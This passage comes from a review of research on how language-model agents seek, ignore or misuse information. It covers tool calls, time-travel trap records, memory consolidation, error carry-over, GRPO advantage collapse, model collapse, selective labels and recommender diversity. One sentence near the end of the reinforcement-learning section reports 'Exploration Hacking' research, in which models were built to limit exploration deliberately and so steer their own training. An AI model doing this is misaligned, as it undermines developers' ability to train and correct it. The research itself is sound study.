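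Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models in 324 scenarios about working with unreliable partners. Each scenario had three decisions with stated probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly, including the value of what each action would reveal. In 15 scenarios, the best first move cost more than the move with the lowest immediate cost but gave the agent useful information. In one, the agent could reserve routes from two advisers at an expected cost of 1.837 or rely on one adviser at 1.860. Relying on one would show whether that adviser was any good, while reserving both would show only whether at least one route had worked. Choosing the single adviser first therefore reduced the expected total cost over three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681.

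OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the informative choice in all 15 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 12 each, Claude Sonnet 5 in one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Some current models therefore explore well without special prompting, which none of the models tested in 2024 did.

### Buying information that cannot help

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on planning tasks such as routing vehicles. It measures the value of a missing fact by how much worse the agent's plan is without it, so a fact that wouldn't change the best plan has no value.

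Many models buy tests they do not need. In another 32 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, the best policy was to test neither partner before starting work. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models bought 108 unneeded tests, 61 of which could not have lowered later costs. In 107 of the 108, the model tested the partner who was certain to stay instead of the one the team might replace. The models' choices seem to have depended on how long a result would remain true, but not on whether it would change what they did.

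In 24 further scenarios, giving the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence didn't reliably improve their choices. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. In the tiger problem, by contrast, showing GPT-4o the probabilities had been enough to make it listen before opening a door.

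It may help more to have the agent estimate how useful an answer would be. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the burden on the user. In a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask.

Agents also call tools they don't need. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built 18 environments with tasks ranging from simple sums to problems that models can almost never solve unaided. On 750 easy tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls. Telling models that calls were expensive tended to cut useful calls along with useless ones. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell about two and a half times as much per call saved on hard tasks as on easy ones. *To Call or Not to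 Call* (2026) found that four of seven models made redundant calls and performed worse.

Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity before they wrote anything. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier could tell them apart 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that the models already know when to call a tool. That reading is generous, because the classifier may rely on features such as the size of the numbers in a sum, which a model's activity can reflect even if the model doesn't use them to decide whether to call a tool. Still, when the researchers used the classifier's output to choose the opening words of each reply, such as "I can solve this directly", tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

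Agents may keep using a source even after explicitly judging it useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant paragraphs, and asked them separately whether each result was useful. The models called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models answered at most 7% of questions and kept searching on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and went on to answer only one of them. When software made it answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right.

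The original prompt mentioned no limit on searches, so the models may have treated further searches as having no downside. When the researchers stated the limit of eight actions, the smaller models tended to answer on the eighth, and doubling the limit moved their answers to the sixteenth. Showing the models a running count of useless results didn't make them stop, and they followed a written stopping rule only partly, if at all.

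### Finding information and not using it

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. Agents saw the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in 37% to 50%. In a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw that text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

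Agents that ignored a planted solution seem to have overlooked it, rather than suspecting a trap or thinking that using it would be cheating. The researchers had another model read the agents' written reasoning in runs where they saw the solution but didn't use it. It found no case of suspicion, and few in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. In the everyday tasks, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the solution at all in 78% of these runs. Written reasoning may leave out an agent's real reasons, but a result from the command-line tasks also suggests oversight. When gpt-oss-120b first saw the file, a message asked it to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant. The message didn't mention the file, but it raised the model's use of the file from 37% to 53%.

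### Records better left unread

In all these tests, looking may waste time or money, but it never takes away an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests agents in a setting where reading can take away options. The agent may read records of past events before it travels back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so it can change only what it hasn't read about. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because reading a record changes what the agent's later actions can achieve.

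In one story, a troupe can perform its dragon dance only if the dragon's head went on the van on Saturday and the agent sends the troupe to the right gate. There is a 70% chance that somebody forgot the head, but the agent can go back to Saturday and load it. A parade notice names the gate, and a photo taken after the van left shows whether the head is still in the hall. The best plan is to read the notice, ignore the photo and load the head, which always works. If the agent looks at the photo first, there is a 70% chance that it sees the head in the hall. The head must then stay there and the dance can't happen, so looking first cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

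In other stories, the lock makes it harmful to read information that would otherwise be useful. In one, a grandfather's calligraphy scrolls need a frame and a booked wall, and the agent can arrange only one of these. There is a 30% chance that the scrolls are already framed and a 60% chance that the wall is already booked. If the agent reads nothing, it should have the scrolls framed, which gives a 60% chance of success. Without the lock, checking the framer's photo first would raise this to 72%, because the agent could book the wall whenever the scrolls were already framed. With the lock, checking the photo lowers the chance of success to 30%.

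Zhang wrote 60 such stories with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. In 30 of them, the agent should leave one record, the trap, unread. In 15, it must read a record that locks nothing it needs to change. In the other 15, the key record does lock a fact but is still worth reading. A program calculates the best action at every step. It gives these average chances of success for three simple policies when the lock applies:

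| Policy | Trap stories | Stories with a harmless key record | Stories with a key record worth its lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| Read nothing | 66% | 50% | 51% |
| Read everything | 40% | 51% | 76% |

An agent therefore can't do well just by reading less. An agent that reads everything does badly even in the second family, because most of those stories also contain a trap.

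Five models played 20,520 episodes in total, including episodes with reminders and other changes to the prompt. The next table covers the 30 trap stories, with 360 episodes for each model under each version. The "no lock" version is the same as the version with the lock, except that reading does nothing beyond providing information. The best policy would have succeeded in 91% of the episodes with the lock.

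| Model | Read the trap, no lock | Read the trap, lock | Lock, reminder in the rule | Lock, reminder on every record | Success with lock, no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 14% | 3% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 27% | 6% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 27% | 1% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 71% | 70% | 45% |

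In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to avoid information is present for all five models, but only DeepSeek Flash pursues it consistently. The two versions differ only in the rule, so the drop from 36% to 4% in how often DeepSeek Flash read the record is good evidence that it leaves the record unread because of the lock. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the trap more often when reading it was harmful.

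Haiku, Luna and Sonnet understood the rule. They played almost perfectly without the lock. When it was present, at least 97% of their avoidable loss came from what they read rather than what they did afterwards. When the trap had locked a change they needed, Haiku attempted that change in 5% of cases and Luna in 2%. Sonnet attempted it in 39%, but only when no plan could still succeed, and it nearly always wrote that the attempt would fail. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, attempted it in 75% of cases and rarely predicted failure. It also did poorly without the lock, so its results are weaker evidence about the lock's effect.

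When a story required the agent to read a harmless record, Haiku read it in 96% of episodes, Luna in 99% and Sonnet in 89%. But in the same stories, Luna and Sonnet also read a harmful record about a quarter of the time. The models found what they needed without checking what else reading a record would do, so they were not simply reading too much or too little.

The reminder was one sentence, "reading a record can make some changes impossible", which followed from the rule and named no record. Putting it once in the rule cut these three models' trap reads by between a third and a half. Putting it on every record, including harmless ones, prevented most trap reads, and the models still read the records they needed. Notes that specified exactly what each record locked worked no better: Haiku read the trap in 4% of episodes, Luna in 12% and Sonnet in none. The three models could evidently work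 out what a record would lock, but did so reliably only with a reminder next to the record. With the detailed notes, GPT-4o-mini read the trap even more often, in 81% of episodes.

The rates depend on the wording. When Zhang paraphrased the rule without changing its meaning, Sonnet's trap reads rose to 77% and Luna's fell to 25%. The test also did not fix how much the models reasoned. Sonnet wrote less than half as much per step as Haiku, and in most stories where a model opened the trap first in only some runs, it wrote less in those runs. Longer reasoning might therefore prevent some of these mistakes, but raising Haiku's effort setting lowered its trap reads only from 28% to 24%.

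Tests of five models with one artificial rule can't establish how often agents make this mistake in ordinary work. Real cases exist, such as opening a message that sends a read receipt or running a test that uses up the only sample, but they seldom come with a written rule. The reminder on every record might also deter agents from reading a record that locks something but is still worth reading. This risk is untested because Zhang tried the reminder only in the trap stories.

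### Misjudging information or overlooking what a read does

In the time-travel stories, the models failed mostly because they didn't notice what reading a record does. The reminder nearly eliminated the mistake in three models, even though it gave no probabilities and didn't single out the trap. To check the stories, Zhang also asked Claude Opus 5.5 directly for the best first action and what each record could lock, and all 420 of its solutions matched the program's.

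Poor estimates of a record's usefulness still contribute to the failures. In 22 of the 30 trap stories, including the dragon's head, the trap record would be useless even if reading it were harmless. An agent that read only what might change its plan would have avoided those traps without reasoning about the lock. In the scrolls story, Haiku did reason about the lock. It calculated that acting at once gave a 60% chance of success and that an unwelcome photo would make success impossible, but it read the photo anyway without comparing the two options. In the same story, DeepSeek Flash wrote that reading "can only reduce our success chance".

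The unneeded tests that Chu and Huang recorded look more like mistakes in judging what information is worth, since the prompt stated the costs and the tests had no hidden effects. But it also matters whether an agent notices that an action would give it information. In seven pairs of matched scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 could learn about a partner either by paying for an audit or by dividing the work in an informative way. In all seven pairs, it bought the audit but chose the uninformative division of work.

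Both sets of results could have the same cause: models may treat anything presented as a record or a test as useful and harmless, and overlook what they could learn from ordinary work. Nobody has tested this directly. An experiment could add a general reminder to every paid test that its result may not change the decision. If models then stopped buying useless tests but kept buying useful ones, their main problem would be noticing when a calculation is needed, rather than doing it.

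## Models and agents that learn from their own output

Many agents built on language models keep notes on past tasks and read them before starting new ones. Nearly all of them also reread the record of their current task at every step. Developers often train models on text that the same model or another one wrote. In all these cases, a system can later use its own mistakes as evidence.

### Agents that rewrite their memory

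The full record of a task is long, so developers often have an agent condense its records into short general lessons and revise those as more tasks come in, which researchers call memory consolidation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it always solved without memory. When the model wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round.

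The researchers then ran the whole procedure ten times on 33 puzzles:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The puzzles were chosen because the model could solve them without memory, which inflates the result in the first row. That selection doesn't explain the drop from 55.1% to 38.5%, because the model was using lessons both times. Longer prompts don't explain it either, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (word fragments) changed accuracy by less than four percentage points.

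An agent's lessons from past tasks can get worse as it gains more experience. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 past tasks but 20% of the time with lessons from 128, the same rate as with no memory. One lesson in such a memory led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something, and deleting that lesson raised the success rate.

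Stronger models have the same trouble. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control of their own notes, including the power to correct and delete entries:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

We should expect scores to fall somewhat from their peak, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually inflated by luck. Comparing the final scores with the scores without memory is more reliable. At the end, two models scored ten points lower with memory than without it, GLM 5.2 scored the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 still scored eight points higher.

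### How lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that had to write lessons after every eight examples often merged different types of puzzle that only looked alike. An agent that could choose what to store eventually kept examples of all six types, but this took 71 steps and 568 examples. Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied, so advice about moving an object misled agents when they had to clean it first. When all the examples were of one kind, the lessons fitted them so closely that the agent could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

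Another experiment changed what the agent could do when it updated its lessons, while keeping the examples and their order the same:

| What the agent could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

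Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but these figures don't clearly support that. Restricting the agent to adding lessons, which ruled out rewriting, gained only 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons as well gained another 20. A faulty lesson seems to do much of its harm by influencing the lessons the agent writes later.

Agents often did better with the raw records than with written lessons. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, GPT-5.4 mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with all the raw records in view, and between 58% and 85% with written lessons, depending on which of four kinds it used. Lessons were occasionally better. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one kind of lesson and at most 70% with raw records. But raw records accumulate, so an agent that works for months can't reread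 them all.

The agents had nothing to gain from losing this information, since they scored lower without it. When they could either keep a record or condense it, they mostly kept it. The loss was therefore a side effect of summarising, much as the active learner's blind spot was a side effect of asking where it expected to learn most.

### Checking a lesson against its source

Lessons can be useful if the agent writes them once and doesn't revise them. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built a fixed memory from an agent's past runs, with up to three lessons from each. On eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5% without memory and 87.0% with the lessons. When each lesson also linked to the run it came from, and the prompt asked the agent to consult that run if in doubt, the average rose to 90.2%.

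The record of a run can show that a lesson drawn from it is wrong. One agent's memory included a rule that a task was complete once an object stood beside a lit lamp. The run that produced the rule contradicted it, but an agent that saw only the rule followed it and failed a task that it could do without memory.

Lee and colleagues collected 355 cases in which an agent with one of five kinds of memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. Another language model judged that 52% of these failures came from following something in memory. In 70 of those, the item was wrong, and in most of the others the agent applied a sound item to the wrong task or misused it.

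Agents also fail by chance. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had previously solved in most attempts. With lessons alone it failed 6.5% of them, and with linked lessons 4.5%. So the lessons prevented more failures on familiar tasks than they caused, and linked lessons did better still. The comparison can't separate the effect of the links from that of the prompt to use them.

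An agent can also lose old skills because its work has changed. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that could store a limited number of written skills and discarded those it used least. After it moved from geometry to number theory, it used its geometry skills less and began to lose them. A low count showed only that the agent had not needed a skill recently. The measured harm was small. A version that protected and merged old skills scored 59.3% on geometry, compared with 58.9% for the ordinary one. Protecting stored memories cut the average loss on old tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%.

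### Mistakes in the record of the current task

Even without a long-term memory, an agent rereads what it has done so far. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it has an even chance of completing

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula and then show that its assumption of constant accuracy fails.

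In one experiment, a model had to keep a running total. It had a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it received a word and added that word's number to the total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured how often the model handled turn 100 correctly. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model became. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history but still got worse as the errors increased.

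Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes most likely continues with more mistakes. Models that reasoned before each answer didn't have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning rarely referred to those answers, and the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Showing other models only the most recent turns also helped, though this works only when a task doesn't depend on anything older.

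The effect of early mistakes on later ones is harder to measure in ordinary work, because a difficult task causes both. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. If only the previous step mattered, the overall error rate would rise from 3.1% to 3.3%, because few steps follow an error. A larger drop in accuracy would require errors to affect more than the next step. The higher error rate after a mistake could also occur because hard steps come close together.

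Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested whether failed actions in an agent's record cause further failure or are simply more common in harder tasks. In ALFWorld, the model Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks when its record contained no failed actions, but 6.7% when failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. The researchers then paused agents partway through a task and inserted one to three failed actions into the record, without changing the simulated house. This lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length. Failed actions in the record therefore reduce success somewhat, but most of the original gap probably reflects harder tasks.

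A single wrong entry can persist when a model copies a value forward from its last answer. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records without reasoning first. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the number in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, although the earlier, correct ones were still in its context. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model corrected itself within two steps in every run.

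### Trying again after a failure

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that error messages made six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, more likely to repeat the action that caused the error. The models chose among four possible tool commands, and the probability they gave the wrong command rose from 0.06 before they tried it to 0.54 after they saw it fail.

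To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the command had been received. The rise was nearly as large, and he attributes 83% of the effect to the models having the command's text to copy. Telling the models not to repeat it didn't help. Replacing the command with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. These models are far smaller than those behind most current agents, so the effect may differ in size in those agents.

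Deleting the failed attempt from an agent's record, which *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) recommends, has had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues deleted one failed action from the record in ALFWorld, the success rate rose by 2 to 2.5 points. In Gumaan's tests, however, deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common. The models always chose the most likely next words, so restoring the text that had led to the mistake produced the same mistake again. An agent that chooses its words partly at random might do something else.

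Yang's case for starting over depends on a model fitted to results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. If the three attempts at each problem were independent, the agent should have solved 98.6% of the problems at least once, but it solved only 81.2%. Yang infers that the error rate per step is 7.1 times as high after a failed attempt. However, the totals would be the same if about a fifth of the problems were too hard for the agent and earlier failures had no effect.

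Agents often have the evidence to correct themselves but don't use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

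Most of this work uses benchmarks, but *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examines 150 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. A language model judged that the chatbot's earlier replies had misled it in about 14% of turns. In one story, for instance, the chatbot confused a new location with an earlier one. The people in these conversations could correct the chatbot, whereas an agent working alone may get no correction.

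### When a model's answers become too alike

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates much of its own training data. It attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful answers more likely. The model can't learn from a method it never tries, just as Rothschild's seller couldn't learn about a price he had stopped charging.

A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each problem several times and compares the results. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the score for answer $i$, called its advantage, as

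$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}.$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

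With $G$ answers, each right with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. For groups of eight:

| Chance that an answer is right | Chance that the group is mixed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

A model that gets a problem right 99% of the time has little left to learn from it, while one that gets it right 1% of the time has a lot to learn but almost never gets a signal. Variety in the model's attempts matters for the same reason. If a model divides its attempts equally between two methods, only one of which works, nearly every group of attempts includes both successes and failures, and the model soon learns which method to use. If it had already settled on the bad method, every attempt would fail and it would keep using that method.

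He and colleagues found that groups with identical rewards affected 28% to 45% of training batches in their tests on mathematics. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had identical rewards at the worst point of training. Identical rewards are not always harmful. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phones, the training signal faded most on tasks where nearly every attempt succeeded.

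Training can make a model's answers more alike. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that this happens when the answers a model already favours tend to be the ones that earn positive advantages. Suppose half of its attempts use one correct method, a quarter use another correct method, and a quarter are wrong. In the simplest form of such training, an update changes the model's preference for a method in proportion to how often the model uses it times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.75. The model's preference for the first method then grows by $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ and its preference for the second by only $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$, even though both methods earn the same reward.

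Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about each next word, while training a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Entropy fell sharply during training, and the model's answers became less varied. Reusing each batch of answers for more updates made entropy fall faster. It also raised the training reward, but it improved average accuracy on similar test problems by less than 1%, and the model solved fewer problems when given 64 attempts at each.

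A model can become more accurate while keeping its outputs varied. When Jin and colleagues added a training term that kept entropy, a measure of this variety, near its starting level, the model did better on a set of competition problems than one trained without the term. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models whose entropy was low throughout training performed worse, but that a difference in entropy only in the last few steps had little effect.

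Some narrowing increases a model's reward, because the model concentrates on its most reliable method. But the reward doesn't favour narrowing beyond that, and the rest is a by-product of reinforcing common answers more often than rare ones. A model could also limit its exploration on purpose. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration Hacking* that models built to do this could influence their training through what they explored.

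### Training on model-generated data

Text and labels written by one model often end up in the training data of the next. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies a program that labels photographs. People post the photographs online with these labels, and the program's developers later collect them to retrain it. Unlike in performative prediction, the photographs don't change, only the labels.

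Suppose a set of photographs shows health workers who look equally likely to be nurses or doctors, and two-thirds of them are labelled "nurse". A program that always gives the more common label will call everyone a nurse. If it labels as many new photographs as the set already contains, and these are added to the set, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A program that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%.

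However, the second program is right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the first. A developer who rewards accuracy therefore has reason to prefer the first program, which distorts the data, even though the distortion isn't what earns the reward. On the distorted set, always answering "nurse" would appear to be right 83% of the time.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between the bias in a model's output and the bias in the data it learned from. If each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the model, the total added bias never exceeds

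$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

If half the new examples come from the model, the limit is twice $\delta$, and if nine-tenths do, it is ten times $\delta$. The proof assumes that $\delta$ doesn't grow as the dataset does. In the experiments, a feedback loop greatly increased gender bias in a system that described who was doing what in a picture. Language models also became more toxic and repetitive, but much less so when they picked words at random according to probability than when they searched for the most likely sentence.

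When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare cases can disappear even if outputs are chosen at random. Suppose 1% of a dataset belongs to some category, and a model trained on it produces that category with a probability of exactly 1%. If the model generates 100 examples for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them belongs to the category. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model would produce it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this process in *Nature* in 2024 and named it model collapse. They found that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose the rarer parts of the original data first.

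Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. In a simple statistical model, replacing the dataset each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If every generation adds its output to all the earlier data, the extra error from each one shrinks, and the total never exceeds

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \dots \approx 1.64$$

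times the error of the first generation. The original data does the same work here as the raw records did for agents that wrote lessons. It limits the damage without removing it, and a developer who collects text from the web can't always tell which of it people wrote.

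## Records of deployed recommenders, policing and hiring systems

A developer who trains a model on generated text can keep the original data as a check. A bank, a police force or a video site often has no such check, because its records cover only the loans it made, the streets it patrolled or the videos it showed. If a bank turns an applicant down, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid, and adding more records of past loans won't show this.

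### Selective labels

Data are selectively labelled when they include an outcome only if an earlier decision allowed someone to see it. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had studied a version of it for decades. They call it verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains. An estimate of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in credit, hiring, policing, child welfare and wildlife conservation.

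A bank wants to know the chance that an applicant would default, given what it has on file about them. But a model trained on the bank's records learns the chance of default only among applicants whom a loan officer approved, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out. Suppose officers approve people with irregular incomes only after an interview that goes well. Few of those borrowers default, so the model rates applicants with irregular incomes as safe. If the bank then replaces the officers with the model, it will lend to people who would have failed the interview.

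Differences between decision-makers can fill part of the gap, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies data of this kind. Suppose the bank divides 200 applicants between two officers at random:

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 60 | 90 |
| Defaults among those approved | 3 | 9 |
| Possible defaults if the officer had approved everyone | 3 to 43 | 9 to 19 |

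If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the 30 extra loans account for about 6 extra defaults, a rate of 20%. Nobody could have inferred that rate from the strict officer's log, which shows a default rate of 5%. Neither log covers applicants whom both officers would refuse, so the default rate for all applicants could still be anywhere from 9% to 19%.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what such data can establish about algorithms that might replace human decision-makers. It also gives conditions under which the data yield a single answer instead of a range. Roughly, the data must include everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval.

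### Whether recommenders narrow what people choose

A recommender's log mostly covers how people responded to the items it showed them, so it contains little information about how they would have responded to other items. A company can find out how a different recommender would have done by running both over the same period and randomly assigning each user to one of them.

In early 2025, Netflix, where recommendations account for about 80% of viewing, ran a test of its recommender. For 60 days, one group of subscribers kept the version in use at the start, while the other received every improvement the company released. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 8.56 million subscribers. All the researchers worked for Netflix at the time.

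The improved recommender spread viewing more widely. It moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly to moderately popular ones, and changed little for the less popular half of the catalogue. The researchers measured concentration as the sum of the squares of the titles' shares, which is the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same title. Concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles people played rose by 1.2%.

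Aridor and colleagues attribute the change to a shortage of data. When few people have watched a title, the recommender has little evidence about who would like it, so it recommends a hit instead. A better algorithm can learn more from the same records. Hits gain little because they already reach their audience, and the most obscure titles still have too few records, so the titles in between gain most.

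Netflix trained the system to increase signs of engagement, such as plays and ratings, and designed none of the improvements to favour less popular titles. Engagement rose as viewing spread out, so the earlier reliance on hits looks like a by-product of weak evidence about viewers' tastes rather than something that increased engagement. But the test compared two versions of a mature recommender for two months, so it can't show how years of recommendations affect what people like.

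Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a statistical model to the viewing of two million Netflix users and estimated what would happen if the company replaced its recommender:

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Diversity of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| The type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% | Much lower |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | Much lower |
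| Random titles | −16% | Barely higher |

By these estimates, either of the replacements that narrowed viewing would also have reduced how much people watched. Most of the recommenders that Barlacchi and colleagues tested on simulated shoppers concentrated demand, but the most accurate one did not, which fits the Netflix result. Real viewers can search for something else or close the app, whereas the simulated shoppers bought on fixed days in fixed quantities.

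Personalisation narrowed individual choices at Spotify. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, each saw a shelf of ten podcasts. One group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age, gender and country, and the other saw podcasts chosen to match their taste in music.

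The personalised shelf increased podcast plays by 28.9%. Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each person's listening by its entropy across categories, which is zero for someone who plays only one category, such as comedy. Among people who played any podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalisation. Differences between listeners grew by 6%.

The listeners in the two groups aren't strictly comparable, because personalisation also attracted people who would otherwise have played no podcasts. The researchers therefore made a separate estimate for people who would have listened either way. These people's listening also became less varied, but they played slightly fewer podcasts, so the overall increase in plays came from newcomers. This counts against the idea that Spotify gained by narrowing people's listening. The recommendations also stayed the same throughout the test,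 so the system couldn't have benefited later from listeners becoming easier to predict. The narrowing was probably a by-product of matching podcasts to people's tastes.

A 2014 study of long-term records from the film site MovieLens, by Tien Nguyen and colleagues, suggests that people's choices may narrow even without a recommender's influence. The range of films the site recommended to each user shrank slightly over time, but users who followed the recommendations narrowed their viewing less than those who didn't. Users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

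Field studies therefore disagree with one another as well as with simulations. The Spotify pattern is the reverse of what Lee and Hosanagar found at an online retailer. Part of the disagreement may arise because Lee and Hosanagar counted products, whereas Holtz and colleagues counted categories. A listener who replaces one true-crime podcast with five others listens to more podcasts but still only one category.

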